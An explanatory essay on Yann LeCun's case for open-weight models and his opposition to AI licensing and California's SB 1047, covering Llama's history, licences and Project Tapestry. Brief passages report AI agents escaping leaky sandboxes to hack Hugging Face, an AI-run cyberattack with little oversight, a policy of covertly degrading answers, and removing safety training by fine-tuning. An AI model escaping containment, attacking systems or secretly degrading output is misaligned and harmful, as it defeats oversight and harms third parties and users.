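# Yann LeCun's case for open-weight AI and against restrictive AI regulation

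## LeCun, Llama and the release of model weights

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He argues that the makers of powerful AI models should let anyone download and alter them, because control of AI by a handful of companies is more dangerous than the misuse that publication allows.

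LeCun favored openness before the present dispute. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, recruited him in 2013 to run a new research laboratory, FAIR. According to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), LeCun's first question was whether the company would open-source its work. For years that mostly meant releasing papers and software tools. The dispute began in 2023, when it came to mean releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

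### What a downloader gets

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts the next word of a text well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without its maker's involvement. The maker of a proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private, and users send text to a server and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may not be public.

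A company that offers a proprietary service controls its customers' access, the price and the model version, and it can monitor what customers do and close their accounts. Someone with the weights can run the model privately, keep the same version for years, study its internal workings and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose at a small part of the original cost. Goldman gives the example of a law firm that trains a model for legal work and owns the result. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of proprietary models, but on their own servers and under their own rules.

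The same freedom lets downloaders remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs and monitor usage. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a downloader can remove it by fine-tuning. Filters and monitoring are separate programs that a downloader can choose not to run. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which named "the removal of safeguards within the model" among the security risks of public weights and also noted "substantial benefits to innovation".

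A release is also permanent. A company can patch or switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot reach copies on other people's disks. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allows Meta to end the agreement with a user who breaks its terms and then requires the user to delete the files, but the user may not comply.

### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta released a chatbot, BlenderBot, in August 2022 to little notice. Its first widely noticed release of this kind was Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, which FAIR released in November 2022 and withdrew after three days because it invented papers and wrote fluent nonsense. Meta released the next one, LLaMA, more cautiously. In *Introducing LLaMA*, posted on 24 February 2023, it offered four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers, whom it approved case by case, and prohibited commercial use. Asked about the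 restrictions, LeCun answered on X that last time "people threw vitriol at our face".

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the model's 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. The New York Times (2023) reported that 4,000 outside researchers had access and that there had been more than 100,000 requests for access. Within days somebody posted the model on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried it, to little effect. "It felt a bit like Swiss cheese," Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman of the attempt to contain the model.

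On 18 July 2023 Meta gave up the attempt and released Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, for research and commercial use. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Llama 3.1 was the high point of the series. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, matched or beat the best proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, estimated that over 90% of the open models in use derived from Llama.

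The run ended with Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 in two versions, Scout and Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that both use only 17 billion parameters for each word they process, out of totals of 109 billion for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick. Meta previewed a far larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it with them. LeCun later conceded to the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the "results were fudged a little bit." In the interview, relayed in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

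### Who decided, and why

LeCun did not build any of the Llama models. In a November 2025 post on X, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025), he said that a small FAIR team in Paris made the first LLaMA, that Meta's product organisation made Llama 2 to 4, and that his own contribution was to push for the open release of Llama 2. He added that he had stopped leading FAIR in 2018. The LLaMA paper supports his account of the first model, since his name is not among its fourteen authors.

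After the leak, Meta's leaders debated on weekly calls whether to open the next model. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, argued in favour. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for a product that customers were used to getting free, and what legal trouble it might face if someone used the model for a hacking spree. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, LeCun recalled that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had pressed hard for release until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." The quotation comes from French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* and agrees with what LeCun had told Goldman two years earlier, that the decision was Zuckerberg's.

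Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"*, a second-hand account of the Financial Times interview, gives LeCun a bigger role. According to the article, Zuckerberg asked LeCun to develop a language model, and LeCun agreed on condition that it be open and free. The narrower account of his role is safer, because this version is hard to reconcile with his own post or with the first LLaMA, which Meta released under a noncommercial licence to approved researchers.

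Zuckerberg was open about his business reasons for releasing Llama. Unlike companies that sell access to their models, Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving Llama away "doesn't undercut our revenue", he wrote in July 2024. Outside developers would also improve the technology at their own expense. Apple and Google, through their app stores, had long set terms for Meta's products on phones, and he did not want a rival to do the same with AI. He hoped Llama would become a standard, as the free operating system Linux had. Some observers remained unconvinced, including Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, who called the policy "the big puzzle" at a time when Meta expected to spend up to $40 billion in a year on capital projects. Anyone who relied on Llama also faced the risk that Meta would one day want to sell its models, since Zuckerberg's reasoning would then no longer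 apply.

### The licences, and the words "open source"

LeCun and Meta commonly call Llama "open source". In the strict sense, open-source AI means a model released with its weights, its code and enough information about the data to study and rebuild it, under a licence without limits on use. Llama 2 fell short on the data, which Meta did not disclose. (The first LLaMA was the reverse case: Touvron and colleagues listed their sources down to the percentage, while Meta restricted the weights.)

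Llama's licence also made it less than fully open. Under the Llama 2 terms, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. Companies that pass that threshold later are unaffected, because the clause was aimed at a few existing giants. Users may not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other language model. They must also follow a use policy that bans, among many other things, military applications, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps the user threshold but drops the ban on improving other models. Instead, it requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

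The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected at once. Its definition rules out discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it argued that the user cap fails the first test and the use policy fails the second. The second test exists because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because no one had to ask permission. In a later post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the organisation called on Zuckerberg and LeCun to change the terms and complained that the newer licences shut out people in the European Union. That complaint is too broad, because Meta tells developers that the restriction applies to Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and limits only the rights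 of companies and individuals based in the EU. EU residents may still use products that others build with those models.

Clegg replied that "no one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words". That is true, but the term "open source" has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some duties. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover models that regulators class as a systemic risk.

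### The AI Alliance

On 5 December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group to promote open development of AI. The founding members included Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and start-ups. Darío Gil, who directed IBM's research, told O'Brien that the future of AI would be based on "the open scientific exchange of ideas" and on open technologies. The alliance was also meant for lobbying. Both it and the Frontier Model Forum, an existing group formed by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, wanted governments to write rules that suited their members' ways of doing business. IBM had supported open software before, as an early backer of Linux against Microsoft.

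The Alliance has not produced anything on the scale of Llama. Its members have published smaller work under its name, such as SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry. LeCun now uses the Alliance to pursue Project Tapestry, his plan for an open model that many institutions would train together.

### After LeCun

Meta's retreat from open weights began while LeCun was still there. In July 2025 Eli Tan of The New York Times, quoted by Siegler, reported that leaders of the company's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. By December, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), Zuckerberg was steering the company towards a model that customers would pay to use.

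LeCun left at the end of that year. His complaints were mostly about research, not Llama. Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI, to run its frontier models and made him LeCun's superior. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that FAIR had been "dying a slow death". The lab was serving the product side's short-term aims, and there was talk of restricting what its scientists could publish. Meta was also betting on language models, which LeCun regards as a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He is now executive chair of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), with Alex LeBrun as chief executive. The company develops world models, systems that learn from video and other sensor data to predict the results of actions. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company raised €1 billion in a single day and describes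 it as open source.

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, on 8 April 2026. It offered the model through its website and app, and gave selected users access to a private API (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta did not release the weights, and Constantin lists the model as closed source.

Six months later the company partly reversed itself. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta gave this version additional safety training because people who download it run it without the company's filters.

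The licence restricts commercial use more than Llama's did. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that a company with total revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. Llama's cap of 700 million users affected only the largest technology firms, while the revenue threshold affects any fairly large company. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must follow a use policy. The terms also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely train another model on it. Internal research and internal applications are free. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant breaches.

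Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open above GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, in capability. He places it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM 5.3, released in August, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model that the American start-up Reflection announced the same week, he counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one. He estimates that the two models cut the gap between the American and Chinese leaders roughly in half. Meta's release did not include its strongest models. Days earlier, the company had launched Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranks level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google, but did not release its weights.

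## His argument that concentrated control is the greater danger

LeCun expects open models to win because they are cheaper and easier to adapt, but his main reason for wanting them to win is political. He thinks people will soon get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and that a few companies should not own them all. While still at Meta, he told a winter school on generative AI that letting a small number of assistants control everyone's "digital diet" would be "extremely dangerous for diversity of thought, for democracy, for just about everything". Gupta reported the talk in *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees*.

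He made the case at greater length in two speeches at the United Nations in New York. On 19 December 2024 he briefed the Security Council, and the record of its *9821st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2024) contains his full statement. On 23 June 2026, after leaving Meta, he gave a keynote at UN Open Source Week. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun told that audience that his message was very similar to the earlier one, which "didn't go very far back then".

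### The premises

Together the speeches make an argument in five steps:

1. AI assistants will mediate most of what people read and learn. Many people already ask an assistant instead of going to a library or a primary source. LeCun expects smart glasses, which will hear and see what their wearer does, to strengthen the habit.
2. No assistant is unbiased. Each one favours some values, political opinions and interests over others.
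3. The best assistants come from a few firms. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, quotes LeCun as placing them on "the West Coast of the US and China".
4. Most countries cannot build their own from nothing, because they lack the money, the computing power or the talent. Some can, he allows, but he calls their models good and "not great".
5. People therefore need open models that anyone can fine-tune for a language, a region or a political outlook. LeCun sees no other way to get a wide choice of assistants, and he says that people need this choice for the same reason they need a varied press.

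The claim about bias has good support. The AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* cites research by Durmus and colleagues (2023), who found that language models default to American and European opinions and that prompting or translation does not fully correct this. In FutureCIO's *Tapestry, a potential solution to build culturally-diverse open models for APAC* (2026), Vincent Caldeira of the software company Red Hat described a more recent study that placed most models close to North American values. Training text is one likely cause. Speakers at an Alliance meeting in June 2026 estimated that about 5% of people speak English as a first language, while English makes up 40 to 50% of the text on the web. Open models are trained on the same web text, so publishing their weights does not by itself reduce the bias. LeCun's argument therefore depends on someone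 retraining the models successfully.

Many governments are trying to build their own models. Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* counts roughly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries outside the US and China, up from about 50 projects in 30 countries in 2024. India's effort gives an idea of how far they have to go. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium of research institutes, has secured 13,640 Nvidia H100 chips and nearly 10 billion rupees (just over $100 million), according to Analytics India Magazine. Its early text model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters, according to India's Department of Science and Technology, while Muse Spark Open is about 280 times as large.

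Recent events have also given LeCun examples of the risks of depending on a few firms. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could give worse answers, without telling them, to users who seemed to be training a competing model. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects above all to the company's assumption that it had the right to make that decision. US export controls then gave foreign customers a political reason to worry. After the controls affected Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, LeCun said that many companies were wary of relying on a model that a government could switch off, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

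His premises still don't fully support his conclusion. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke after him at the Security Council, shared his concern that a few large corporations and select nations dominate AI. She asked for public investment in computing and research, and for a multilateral research institute. Governments could also use competition law, or regulate AI assistants as they regulate broadcasters. LeCun's ranking of concentration above misuse also depends on the dangers of misuse being fairly small, as he believes they are.

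In the 2026 speech, LeCun said, "In the end, people will just use the best system that's around." A newspaper with less money than its rivals can still find readers who like its views, but if LeCun is right about assistants, few people will use an open model that trails the proprietary leaders. A wide choice of open models will then do little for democracy unless they catch up, and he cites the history of the internet as a reason to think they will.

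### Linux and the cost of training

LeCun recalls that in the late 1990s, anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines from companies such as Sun Microsystems and Hewlett-Packard and run proprietary operating systems on them. Within a few years, cheap standard hardware with open software had "completely wiped out" that arrangement. Mobile networks also moved to open software, with cell towers running on Linux and most phones other than the iPhone running an open operating system. He told the Security Council that infrastructure software "always" ends up open source, and that open models will therefore dominate AI.

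"Always" is too strong, as his exception for the iPhone suggests, but open-source software has an impressive record. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* notes that all of the world's top 500 supercomputers run Linux, as do Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

Linux, however, could be improved by any programmer with an ordinary computer, who could write a correction, test it and send it in. The system grew out of a great many such contributions. A large language model gets most of its general ability from long training runs on thousands of chips, and that work is hard to split among volunteers. Konwinski, who shares LeCun's fear of concentration, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. He concedes that even a well-funded open research commons will not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money will lead its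 researchers to methods the labs have overlooked.

In the discussion after his keynote, LeCun answered the point about scarce hardware by recalling the glut of fibre-optic cable that followed the dot-com crash (Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*). He suggested that AI hardware might become cheap in the same way, and that many more organisations could then afford large-scale training. He also pointed to the gap between investment in AI and the revenue it brings in.

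A glut is possible, but the comparison with fibre-optic cable makes his case look stronger than it is. Cable stays useful for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Cheap chips would also help the leading labs, which could use them to train larger models. Open developers might then match today's best models but never catch up with the best models available at the time.

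LeCun adds that the market wants open platforms because they are cheaper and more secure, and because users can run them locally to protect their privacy. Those are good reasons to use an open model once it exists, but they do not explain who will pay to train it, as Meta's advertising business did for Llama.

### The printing press

LeCun uses the printing press to argue that governments should not restrict access to models. He told the Security Council that AI's effect on society may be more like that of the printing press than that of the industrial revolution, because AI spreads knowledge. By 2026 he was arguing that limiting access to AI for security reasons is like limiting the use of the press in the 15th century, and he called such limits "akin to medieval obscurantism".

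The analogy to printing fits a model that answers questions. Rulers who licensed printers could influence what their subjects read, and a government that decided who may have model weights would gain a similar power.

The comparison with a book fits less well when a model acts. A book on lock-picking describes how to open a door, but the reader still has to do it. An AI agent with access to a computer can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. LeCun's own picture of the future is closer to the agent. He told the Security Council that everyone would have "a virtual staff of AI assistants", which implies systems that carry out tasks.

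LeCun replies that getting a recipe is not the same as building a weapon, and that defensive uses of AI tend to keep pace with offensive ones. The first point has some force for biological weapons, since somebody still has to do the laboratory work. It is much weaker for computer attacks, because a malicious program written by a model is already the weapon, and LeCun grants that language models are smart in coding and mathematics. The second point needs evidence that defenders can keep up, which the history of printing does not provide.

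### Do open weights disperse power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in Nature in 2024 that power over AI may stay concentrated even if open models are good and governments leave them alone. Openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model, they wrote, but it does not by itself make the industry less concentrated. Large companies still hold most of the computing power and data, and they control the main software tools for building models.

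Chips are the most obvious bottleneck. LeCun says that large language models need enormous amounts of memory to run, and many organisations that download one will have to rent hardware from a cloud company, though they can move the weights to another if they choose. LeCun also argues that many uses do not need the largest models. Asked how AI could help poorer countries, he imagined a farmer looking at a crop through smart glasses and asking what disease it had. He preferred simple, inexpensive models for such work, provided that the cost of running them keeps falling. Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, which supports his argument about using models, but training one remains out of reach for nearly everybody.

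The company that releases a model also writes the licence, and it can keep the next model to itself, as Meta did with the first Muse Spark. The Regulatory Review contrasts Llama with Linux, which it says had no big technology company behind it. IBM did back Linux early, but no backer could withdraw it. Under the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributes a modified version of Linux must pass on the source code and the same freedoms. Llama's users had no such guarantee about future versions.

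They do keep the copies they have, but a model loses value as better ones appear. The U.S. State Department's *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* uses this to argue against national models altogether. It argues that a country does not become sovereign by "hoarding a model that will be obsolete within the year", and should instead build up the knowledge of its own firms and institutions on top of a shared foundation. The department has an interest in this argument. Consensus Drift observes that Washington presents sovereignty as something American technology can deliver. But the department's point about ageing is sound, and it applies to any country that waits for somebody else's next release.

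An open ecosystem can also have dominant firms. LeCun told the Security Council that developers had published 85,000 models derived from Llama. He offered this as evidence of variety, but all of them started from one company's work. Open-source Linux ended Sun's hold on the server market, and Amazon and Microsoft then built enormous cloud businesses on it.

Events after Llama faltered partly support LeCun's argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems, under a licence that permits almost any use. Developers who had relied on Llama could switch to R1, and later to models from other Chinese firms, without asking permission. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity adapted R1 in just the way LeCun has in mind, fine-tuning it to answer questions on which the original repeated the Chinese government's position and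 publishing the result.

By July 2026, though, he saw no credible Western provider of open platforms. "They're all Chinese," he said. Open weights had made it easy to change supplier, which limits what any one supplier can demand, but they had not produced a wide range of suppliers, and the strongest were all Chinese companies under the same government. Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam have since improved the Western options.

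### Project Tapestry

LeCun's best answer to these objections is a model that no single company owns. He has promoted the idea for almost three years, he says, and tried to interest Meta's leaders in it, but "that didn't quite fly". The AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry in April 2026, with LeCun as chief science adviser. About 30 researchers and institutional partners met in Paris on 7 and 8 May to plan it. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) and the slides of Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, describe a cycle:

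1. The consortium chooses a base model. It intends to start from an existing open-weight model and to train its own later.
2. A central node sends the weights to the partners, which may be countries, universities or companies.
3. Each partner trains the model further on its own data, with its own machines.
4. The partner sends back the changes in the weights, which LeCun calls parameter vectors. The data stays where it is.
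5. The central node reviews the changes, merges them into the base model and sends out the new version. Then the cycle starts again.
6. Any partner can fine-tune the result for its own language, laws or industry, and keep that version for itself.

The simplest way to merge the partners' models is to average their weights. If the base model has weights *w* and partner *k* finishes its training with weights *w_k*, the new base is *w* + Σ *a_k*(*w_k* − *w*). The shares *a_k* add up to 1 and might reflect how much data each partner used. Tapestry's engineers also want to audit each contribution and undo any that turns out badly, which requires more than averaging.

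Federated learning, a related method, can already train phones to recognise faces without sending the owners' photographs to a server. It involves millions of small devices, whereas Tapestry would have tens of large partners with different hardware, each training for longer between merges.

Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic, one of the workshop's organisers, calls the guiding principle "anti-capture", meaning that partners should not lose what they helped to build because somebody else changed strategy. The design still has a centre, and whoever runs it decides which changes enter the shared model. Partners could leave with their own versions, but they would have to improve them alone.

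The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results, from 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, and when one site dropped out, training continued at the others. This shows that the basic cycle works on a small scale.

In the same experiments, merging half as often left the result about a third worse, with the total amount of training held constant. Frequent merging is hard for partners on different continents because sending a large model's weights takes a lot of network capacity. The Indian site, which had more chips and a better connection than the Australian one, also finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. If that pattern persists, the partners with the weakest hardware, whom the project most wants to include, will have little influence on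 the shared model.

Privacy is a further obstacle, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and a change in its weights may reveal something about the data behind that change. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site assigns a working group to this leakage and to two possible defences. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the model, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Secure aggregation gives the central node only the sum of everyone's changes. It would be hard to combine with the plan to inspect and undo individual contributions, because it hides them.

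In a statement from the AI Alliance, LeCun called Tapestry "a test" of whether frontier AI can be open infrastructure. At the end of November 2026, Tapestry had not released a base model of its own. Its roadmap aimed for a small one, trained from scratch, by the end of the year. It planned to attempt a frontier model in the summer of 2027 or later, if the project could find enough computing power, data and money.

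In early work, Tapestry trained a model further on culturally grounded material. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. Perplexity's version of R1 suggests that fine-tuning can alter a model's answers on chosen topics. But LeCun's comparison with the press depends on communities being able to give a shared model their own outlook in everyday use, which Tapestry has not yet achieved.

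## His campaign against licensing and SB 1047

Project Tapestry's partners will need the right to publish whatever model they train. Since 2023, LeCun has campaigned against laws he thinks would take away that right, including federal licensing schemes and SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most expensive AI models.

### Applications, not research

In 2021, before Meta released Llama, LeCun told AFP, "I am generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than ..." according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. Under such a rule, a government would check a system that reads medical scans or steers a car, but would leave researchers free to build and publish the general model inside it. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, later made the same objection to SB 1047, calling it a "fundamental mistake" to regulate a general-purpose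 technology instead of its applications, according to VentureBeat.

The rule makes practical sense for many products. A language model can draft a letter or help design a drug, and its maker cannot foresee every use. A medical regulator knows roughly what a safe diagnostic tool must do, but nobody has a comparable standard for a model in general.

But the rule works only if there is someone between the model and the harm whom the law can regulate. A company that sells hospital software has to satisfy a regulator first, but a person who downloads a model, strips its safeguards and plans an attack sells no product and asks for no approval. The attack is already a crime, but punishment comes afterwards, and only the model's maker was in a position to test beforehand what the model could do.

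Some harms begin even earlier, during development. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. LeCun blamed poor design and oversight, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The agents should have stayed in sandboxes, or closed test environments, but LeCun said "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". If he is right about the cause, the obvious remedy is a standard for how laboratories contain their agents, which would regulate research and development.

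### The licensing proposals of 2023

Under a licensing law, a developer needs government approval before training or releasing a model. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from anyone who broke its safety standards. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source efforts. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a similar framework. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. Congress enacted neither proposal.

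Licensing is a particular problem for open-weight models. A regulator can approve a proprietary model on condition that its maker monitors users and withdraws the model if something goes wrong. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot promise to do either, so the regulator would have to judge all later uses once, before release.

LeCun attacked the idea in posts on X in October 2023. He told Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that their "fear-mongering" was giving ammunition to corporate lobbyists. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* lists the lobbyists as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Other reports of the posts name Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead of Sutskever. LeCun accused the lobbyists of using safety as a pretext for rules that would favour their own companies.

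### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun is alleging regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues define in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. He has in mind the classic version that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms support strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers cannot afford to comply.

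Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, and most worried instead that companies would secure weak rules or none. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The study also lists LeCun among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

SB 1047 tested the charge that large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, since companies with that aim should have welcomed a strict bill. Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI eventually did too. Anthropic asked for extensive changes, above all for less enforcement before any harm had occurred, and later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's opposition is weaker evidence against the charge than Google's, because OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks, and Altman had proposed a federal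 licence.

LeCun increasingly directed the charge at Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using dubious studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation. But the attackers had used Anthropic's own proprietary model, so the report was poorly suited to turning people against open ones.

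His account of Amodei's motives has also shifted. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", which suggests that Amodei believes his own warnings. On 22 November he wrote on X that ever since GPT-2, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and so that he would stay in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). A person can sincerely fear a technology and also profit from rules against it, but the fear still needs an answer on its merits.

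The reference to GPT-2 has some merit. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was a vice-president of research, withheld the full version of that language model as too dangerous. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), cites a Cornell test of how credible the model's text was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size, which was already public, scored 6.72. So withholding the full version achieved little by then. But OpenAI published it that November, which seems at odds with the claim that the people involved wanted open models outlawed.

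Amodei denies the charge. In July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). He does want mandatory safety tests for capable models, both open and closed. Depending on their design, these tests could block the release of an open model but allow the sale of a similar proprietary model with filters, and Anthropic would gain customers. This possible benefit justifies some suspicion, but LeCun is inferring Anthropic's motive from it.

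His critics can make the same inference about him. While he campaigned against SB 1047, his employer, Meta, was writing to lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The dates are in his favour, since he stated his rule two years before the first LLaMA and has repeated it more fiercely since leaving Meta. But he still has an interest in the outcome, because he chairs AMI Labs, which Kitson describes as open source. The text of SB 1047 can settle what the bill would have done, whatever either side's motives were.

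### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it heavily before it passed in August. The table compares the first draft, State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), with the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | First draft, 7 February 2024 | Final text, 29 August 2024 |
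|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Versions modified by others | No level of spending makes the modifier responsible | Whoever fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, becomes the responsible developer |
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities and certify this under penalty of perjury, or else adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year |
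| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives on computers that "a person" holds or controls | Training, and copies that the developer controls |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; penalties up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Attorney general; penalties up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |

Neither version of SB 1047 was a licensing law, because developers did not need official approval to train or release a model. Under the final version, a developer assessed the risk itself and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

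The first draft of SB 1047 would have placed a heavy burden on developers who release open weights. They would have had to rule out dangerous capabilities, even those that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The shutdown clause did not make clear whether "a person" meant the developer or anyone with a copy. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the March 2024 version, which protected a developer that made an honest mistake if it reported the error and stopped operating the model. A company that had already published the weights could not have stopped other people from running their copies.

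The final standard, reasonable care, is familiar from negligence law. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols. For a model that cost $150 million in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $15 million, and the attorney general could also seek damages or an injunction. These penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, death, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

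### Llama under the bill

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Training the largest Llama of 2024 took 38% of the computing needed to reach the bill's threshold, so the model fell outside the bill. If Meta had followed it with a model of 650 billion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens, the training would have taken about 1.01 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would have applied if the computing cost more than $100 million.

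Under SB 1047, Meta would have had to write its safety protocol before training and test the model before release. It would have needed a way to shut down copies on its own servers, but not copies on other people's servers. If another company had then fine-tuned the model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, that company would have taken over the duties for its own version. Few companies would have used that much computation for fine-tuning, since it is about four-fifths of what went into Llama 3.1 405B.

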